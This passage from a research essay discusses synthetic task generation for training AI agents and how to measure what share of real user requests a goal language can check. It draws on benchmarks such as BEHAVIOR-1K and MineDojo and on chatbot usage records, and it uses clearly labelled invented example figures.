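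In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to create 73,883 simulated tools and 79,925 tasks with automatic checks. Training on them improved models of several sizes on a range of benchmarks, including some that use real software interfaces. The researchers conclude that the skills "may transfer to some real environments". Testing on real software is an important step beyond testing on simulated tools, but it doesn't show that the tasks resemble what users would ask for.

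The way researchers generate these tasks gives some reason to doubt that the tasks reflect what users need. *DIVE* runs the tools first, then writes a question that their output answers. This makes the answer easy to verify, but because the question depends on whatever the tools returned, it may be one that nobody needs to ask. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) instead has a model write each task together with a Python program that checks it. Another agent then attempts each task several times, but like XLand's filter, this can measure only difficulty.

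People can guide the generator without writing tasks. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) used eight kinds of app chosen by the researchers, including shopping, music, finance and fitness, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the apps. The list is a very rough human estimate of the distribution of user requests. It rules out many useless tasks with almost no human effort, but it doesn't show whether people ask a music app to play a song more often than to delete a playlist.

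### What carries over to agents that act in a world

All these language models were first trained on human text. The experiments test only the last stage of training, so they can't show whether checkable tasks could replace the earlier human data. R1-Zero needed no demonstrations of mathematical reasoning, but its starting model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems, whereas an untrained XLand agent has to learn even how to pick things up.

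The few thousand readable solutions that improved R1's chat scores probably worked partly because of pretraining too. The model had already been trained on many explanations and conversations, so the examples mainly had to show it which style to use. The Playhouse agent that learned to clear a table from an hour of demonstrations had a similar advantage. A robot without comparable earlier training would probably need far more human data to improve as much.

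The damage to answer quality seems more likely to carry over, because its explanation doesn't depend on language. Suppose a robot has learned from people to set cups down gently, and then practises with a reward that depends only on whether the cup is on the table and how quickly it got there. Being gentle takes time and adds no reward, so the robot may stop doing it. A similar remedy might work, with y in Yoon and colleagues' formula as a sequence of movements and p(y | x) as the probability that the original imitation policy would make them. The Interactive Agents Team did something related when it kept training its agent to imitate people during reinforcement learning.

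Checklists would be harder to transfer. A language model could easily write one for "Set a cup down near me" to check whether the cup is upright, whether the speaker can reach it and whether anything spilled. A judge can read the whole answer to a text request, but it would have to assess the cup task from a video or the simulator's records. Vision-language models can also change their verdict on the same robot recording when only the wording of the goal changes.

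## Surveys and usage records: how much of what people ask is covered

Earlier calculations had to invent a value for c, the share of real requests that a goal language can state. A few people who know the goal language could measure c without training an agent. They would write programs for a sample of real requests and carefully compare them with what the askers would accept. Existing surveys and usage records supply part of what this requires, though researchers mostly collected them for other purposes.

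### A way to measure coverage

A study could proceed in six steps:

1. Record requests at random as people make them, over a period long enough to include weekends and different seasons. Keep the vague, rude and impossible ones. Researchers who drop a request because their simulator can't handle it are throwing away one of the failures they set out to count.
2. Group the requests by goal. Two requests belong together if one success check would serve both, however differently people word them.
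3. Give each group to at least three people who know the goal language, and have them work separately. Each of them writes a success check or reports that the language can't express one.
4. Test the checks against the person who made the request. Show her about ten outcomes, including several borderline ones, and ask which she would accept. Then run every check on the same outcomes. Showing her a few of them twice reveals how consistent she is, which limits how well any program could agree with her.
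5. Weight each group by its share of all requests. If v(x) is the fraction of writers whose check agreed with the asker on at least nine outcomes out of ten, the estimate is c = Σ p(x)·v(x).
6. Publish the disagreements along with the average, both among the writers and between the checks and the asker.

The threshold of nine out of ten is arbitrary, but it has to be high. If half the outcomes are acceptable, even a check that accepts everything will agree with the asker five times out of ten.

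Suppose the goal language belongs to a household simulator. Its predicates can express whether one object is in, on or beside another, and whether something is open, switched on, clean or hot. A check uses only the final state. The table shows invented results for 100 requests of ten kinds, with three writers.

| Request | Times asked | Writers who produced a check | Checks that agreed with the asker |
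|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn the lights off." | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| "Put the milk back in the fridge." | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| "Wipe the table." | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| "Tidy up in here." | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| "Bring me a cup of tea." | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| "Shut the door quietly." | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Where are my keys?" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Feed the cat at six." | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "No, the other one." | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "Keep an eye on the soup." | 3 | 0 | 0 |

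One of the checks for "Wipe the table" accepted a clean table whose contents were on the floor. Two of the checks for tea accepted a cold cup. For "Tidy up in here", the writers chose three different arrangements, and the asker disliked all of them.

The writers produced a check for 71 of the 100 requests. At least one check agreed with the asker for 59 requests, and all three did for 34. The weighted average, c, is 47%. Any of these four numbers could fairly be called the language's coverage, so papers that report coverage should specify which one they use. The 71% mostly measures vocabulary. The gap between 59% and 34% comes from requests that the language can express but a programmer might easily express wrongly.

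Sampling adds its own uncertainty. If the 100 requests came from 100 different people, the standard error of the 47% would be about four percentage points.

### Requests that haven't come up yet

The example is unrealistic in one important way, which is that even its rarest kind of request came up three times. Real samples usually contain many things that somebody asked for just once, and these reveal how much is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise. If a sample of N requests contains n₁ kinds that occur exactly once, then

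probability that the next request is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

This is because a request removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is absent from the rest of the sample only if that kind occurred once, which is true of n₁ of the N requests.

Suppose a sample of 1,000 requests contains 400 kinds, 250 of which occur only once. Then an estimated 250/1,000, or about a quarter, of future requests will be of kinds not in the sample. Even if the designers wrote a perfect check for all 400 kinds, the checks would cover only about 75% of future requests.

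Collecting more requests helps slowly when the tail is long. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical of a long tail.

| Requests sampled | Kinds seen once | Estimated share of new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

If the estimate kept falling at this rate, it would drop below 1% after about two billion requests. For a television remote with 40 buttons, a thousand presses would probably bring it to zero.

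The designers don't need this estimate if they fixed their goal language before anyone drew the sample, because the share of sampled requests that the language covers is then a fair estimate for all requests, including kinds that nobody sampled. But once they add predicates to fix failures they found in the sample, it overstates coverage, and they need either a new one or the Good–Turing correction.

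Showing that a language covers nearly all requests takes a lot of work, even if the language is fixed. If it handles n random requests without failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Certifying 99% coverage therefore takes about 300 requests without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. Each request needs its own writers, outcomes and asker.

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on the grouping in step 2. Counting tea and coffee as one kind of drink gives fewer kinds that occur once than counting them separately. The grouping is right if one check works for the whole group, which only steps 3 and 4 can establish.

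### What people want a household robot to do

The best available evidence for physical tasks comes from *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. The researchers gathered candidate activities from time-use surveys and the titles of WikiHow articles, then asked 1,461 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them.

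The survey collected 50 ratings for each of 2,090 activities. Average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor had the highest averages, and recreation such as playing games had the lowest. The benchmark consists of the 909 most wanted activities plus 91 from an earlier version.

For each activity, a person without special training used a visual interface to write a definition in BDDL, a logic-based language that describes the starting conditions and the goal. The language has predicates for states such as cooked, folded and filled. A script can use these definitions to check success in all 1,000 activities.

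It would be circular to call this 100% coverage, because Li and colleagues removed whatever the simulator or BDDL couldn't handle before they ran the survey. They give an example for each reason:

| Reason for removal | Example |
|---|---|
| The simulator lacks the physics or chemistry | Steaming clothes |
| It involves making or consuming media | Reading a book |
| It takes more than a day | Drying seeds overnight |
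| It needs a sense other than sight | Sweetening food |
| The arrangement is too fine for BDDL | Setting up a nativity scene |
| It depends on a brand | Spraying Windex |
| It involves other people or live animals | Asking for a raise |

Respondents therefore never rated these activities, so nobody knows how much they would have wanted them. Most people probably don't need a robot to read books for them, but the rule about people and animals also excludes a good deal of caring work. The researchers don't report how many activities each rule removed. The pool shrank from more than 180,000 article titles to 2,090 activities, but some of that drop came from removing duplicates, so the ratio isn't a useful measure of coverage.

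The remaining activities required a much richer simulator and language than XLand's. Li and colleagues added liquids, cloth and soft objects, along with rules such as one that turns dough into a pie once the oven is hot enough. They also had to fix some predicates. In the earlier version, a window open by a crack counted as open, which isn't what most people mean by the word. The new version leaves a range between "open" and "closed" that counts as neither.

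One of their comparisons comes close to a real coverage figure. Habitat 2.0, another household simulator, could support only 23% of the 1,000 activities. This figure measures what a simulator can represent, so it is closer in kind to the 71% in the invented example than to the 47%.

The survey also leaves out three things that step 5 and step 6 would need. People rated how much they wanted help, not how often. Someone may want a robot's help with cleaning the bathtub much more than with the lights, but she might ask for the first once a week and the second five times a day. Each activity has only one definition, so we can't tell how much the writers would have disagreed. Five experienced annotators rated definitions 4.975 out of 5 on average for being reasonable, but it is easier to approve a definition on paper than to accept every outcome that would satisfy it. Finally, only 5.74% of respondents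 reported a disability, although disabled and elderly people might have the most use for such a robot. Li and colleagues suggest surveying both groups separately.

An agent may fail to learn an activity even when there is a check for it. The researchers trained agents on three of the activities with a reward only for success. An agent that controlled the robot's joints directly never succeeded at any of them, while agents with ready-made actions such as "pick" and "wipe" succeeded 42% to 88% of the time. These 2024 baselines are a poor guide to what current methods could achieve, but they show that c and the success rate can differ widely.

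### Checkable and creative tasks in Minecraft

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides Minecraft tasks by whether a program can easily check them. The 1,581 "programmatic" tasks come from templates for surviving, gathering materials, making tools and fighting. The 1,560 "creative" tasks have no simple success criterion. The researchers wrote 216 of these, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and had GPT-3 generate the other 302.

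About half of the 3,141 tasks have a scripted check, but that share doesn't measure how much of what players want can be checked. The templates vary the terrain, starting equipment and quantity, so adding one more quantity to each template would raise the share without covering any new kind of request. Fan and colleagues also searched YouTube specifically for creative tasks, so the 1,042 tasks they found there can't show what share of tutorials have a checkable goal.

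The boundary between the two groups is also blurry. *MineDojo*'s creative list includes "grow cactus up to the sky", and a program could measure the height of a cactus. *MCU* (2023), a later evaluation framework for Minecraft agents, notes that two entries on the list are "build nether portal". The game has a special block for an active portal, so a program could probably check that too. *MCU* also reports that even people can't complete many of the creative tasks, so some of them aren't realistic requests.

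Tutorials are a biased sample because players make videos about things that are worth showing off or hard to work out. They are unlikely to film dull errands such as collecting ten pieces of wood. The 1,042 tutorial tasks would still be good material for steps 3 and 4. Three programmers could each try to write checks for a random hundred of them, and players could judge the borderline results.

In the meantime, Fan and colleagues used human data instead. They trained a model on narrated YouTube videos to estimate how well a clip of the agent matches an instruction, and used the model's score as the reward.

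### What people ask chatbots for

Requests to language models are far better recorded than requests to robots. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared such requests with research datasets. GPT-4 described the task in each of 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to upload. Three graduate students checked 100 of these descriptions and found none plainly wrong.

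The researchers then classified 2,911 English text datasets in a similar way. Question answering and text classification made up more than two thirds of the datasets, while almost all the users' requests called for free-form writing. Requests for advice, design, planning, discussion, analysis and evaluation accounted for about 23% of the ShareGPT samples, and the researchers argue that research has mostly neglected them. InstructGPT's developers had seen a similar mismatch between public datasets and their customers' prompts.

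This compares two lists of categories, which is weaker than measuring coverage, because a question-answering dataset may also teach a model a good deal that helps it give advice. Counting datasets also gives a small one the same weight as a large one.

GPT-4 used 13,783 different labels for the ShareGPT tasks. The number of labels that occurred once can't exceed that total, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next task gets a new label is at most 13,783/94,145, or about 15%. But the labels don't correspond well to kinds of goal. "Recipe suggestions", "cooking tips" and "cooking advice" were separate labels until the researchers merged them, and duplicates like these make the tail look longer than it is. Broad labels have the opposite effect. "Email editing" is a single label, though a job application and a message to a landlord would need different checks.

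*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected a million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share everything they typed. This avoids one problem with ShareGPT, whose users picked out the conversations they were proud of. WildChat is probably the best public source for step 1, since anyone can read the actual requests.

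WildChat reflects the people who wanted free access through that website. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in a later edition's daily traffic that did not seem to be conversation, and used only the data from before September 2024. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, showed a cluster of requests for prompts for the Midjourney image generator in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in another large public log. A classification in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that searching for information was the main use in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, while requests for support were most common in German, English and Japanese.

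Researchers often clean these logs before using them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, left out WildChat conversations that were adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, including some whose input was too ambiguous to categorise. Leaving these out makes sense for studying how conversations go wrong, but in a study of coverage it would remove requests that a goal language is especially likely to fail on.

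### ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026

The companies' records are much larger, but outsiders see only summaries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. According to OpenAI, the study analysed 1.5 million conversations.

OpenAI now publishes monthly figures based on a million messages from adults on its consumer plans. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, writing 21.4% and information seeking 20.2%. Writing had fallen from 34.1% in July 2024. A task generator matched to the July 2024 proportions would have been producing far too large a share of writing tasks two years later.

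The figures, and any p(x) calculated from them, also depend on what counts as one request. Information seeking was 18.3% in the monthly series for June 2025 but 24% by mid-2025 in the 2025 study, although both used the same instructions for classifying messages. Search Engine Journal notes that the study took only one message from each conversation, and this may explain part of the difference. If half of all conversations consisted of a single factual question and the other half each contained four messages about a piece of writing, factual questions would make up 50% of conversations but only 20% of messages.

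The broadest recent report on Claude comes from its developer, Anthropic (2026). The June edition sorts conversations into more than 30 types by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

It also shows why the sampling period matters. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each relied on a seven-day sample, which could easily have missed such a peak.

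Anthropic also found that when people wrote a blog post or article in its chat product or in Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of messages. This complicates step 3, because a check based on the first message would miss anything the user asked for in the other 12 rounds.

Which requests are common also varies widely between records of different users. Programming is the clearest case, because developers can check so much of it automatically. The September ChatGPT figure below comes from Rijo (2026), *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and the February Claude figure comes from The Decoder (2026).

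| Record | Source | Share about programming |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, 2023 | Ouyang and colleagues | 19.9% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | The Decoder | 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Anthropic | About a sixth |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, September 2026 | Rijo | 4.6% |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions, some from what each record leaves out, and some from differences among users. The ChatGPT series excludes Codex, OpenAI's separate coding product, while Anthropic counts Claude Code separately in its June report. In 2025, coding made up more than half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide, according to Anthropic.

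The choice of usage record could change c a great deal. Suppose a task space covers 90% of programming requests and 20% of everything else. Its coverage would be about 23% if programming made up 4.6% of requests, as in the ChatGPT record, and about 45% if it made up 35%, as in the Claude record. A coverage figure therefore means little without a description of whose requests it is based on.

Use also seems to be spreading beyond the most common tasks. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai accounted for 24% of use in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities. In the 74 countries with complete data, the ten most common activities averaged 56.0% of these messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The 19% and 51.1% aren't comparable, because broader categories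 always put more use into the top ten. But both classifications show use becoming less concentrated, which makes any fixed list of tasks go out of date faster.

### What people don't ask for

Usage logs contain only the requests that people thought worth making. If users believe a system can't do something, or have tried once and given up, the log will contain few requests for it, however much they want it done. The Interactive Agents Team saw the same effect when players gave easier instructions to agents that seemed less competent.

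A study of scientists gives some idea of how large this effect could be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and surveyed 528 scientists. The scientists ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, but it appeared in only 4.2% of Claude sessions. Data gathering ranked second and took up an estimated 28.6% of researchers' time, compared with 11.5% of sessions.

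Anthropic suggests several explanations. Gathering data often involves physical work that Claude can't do. Some scientists may prefer to have their own ideas or may think current AI is bad at generating them, and some ideas probably come up in sessions that the classifier labelled as something else. Usage records may therefore miss demand from scientists who gave up asking AI for hypotheses, but not from those who enjoy forming their own.

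Chat logs are especially uninformative about physical requests. People don't ask a chatbot to set a cup down near them, and Anthropic finds that jobs in transport, food preparation and construction are under-represented in Claude sessions. In BEHAVIOR-1K's survey, people could say what they wanted from a robot that doesn't exist yet, but only for tasks on the survey's list. A household study would probably need both recordings of what people ask one another to do and open questions about what they would ask a capable robot to do.

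None of these usage studies records whether a program could check the result, and their categories are too broad to infer it. "Practical guidance" includes tutoring and how-to advice, so it can contain both a sum with one right answer and a question about how to get fit. Researchers would have to go back to the individual messages to find out how much of that 28.1% is checkable.

### No direct figure for XLand

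None of these surveys and usage studies directly measures how much of what people ask can be expressed in XLand's goal language or a similar one, and neither do the tests of the XLand agents. Such a measurement may exist elsewhere, but none of this work cites one. The closest equivalent comes from work on databases, in which Wang and colleagues' grammar could express 52% of the calendar questions that crowd workers made up.

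BEHAVIOR-1K gives a rough upper limit on how many of its activities XLand's physics could support. Li and colleagues report that more than half of the activities would be impossible to simulate without liquids, cloth and other soft materials. XLand simulates only rigid bodies, so it could support less than half of the list even if every household object were added. The true figure must be lower, because many of the remaining activities involve heating, switching or cleaning things.

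A researcher could easily get a better estimate by counting how many of the 1,000 BDDL definitions have goals that specify only where objects are. That count would still give every activity equal weight, however common it is. It would also overstate XLand's coverage, because activities that no simulator could handle were removed before the survey.
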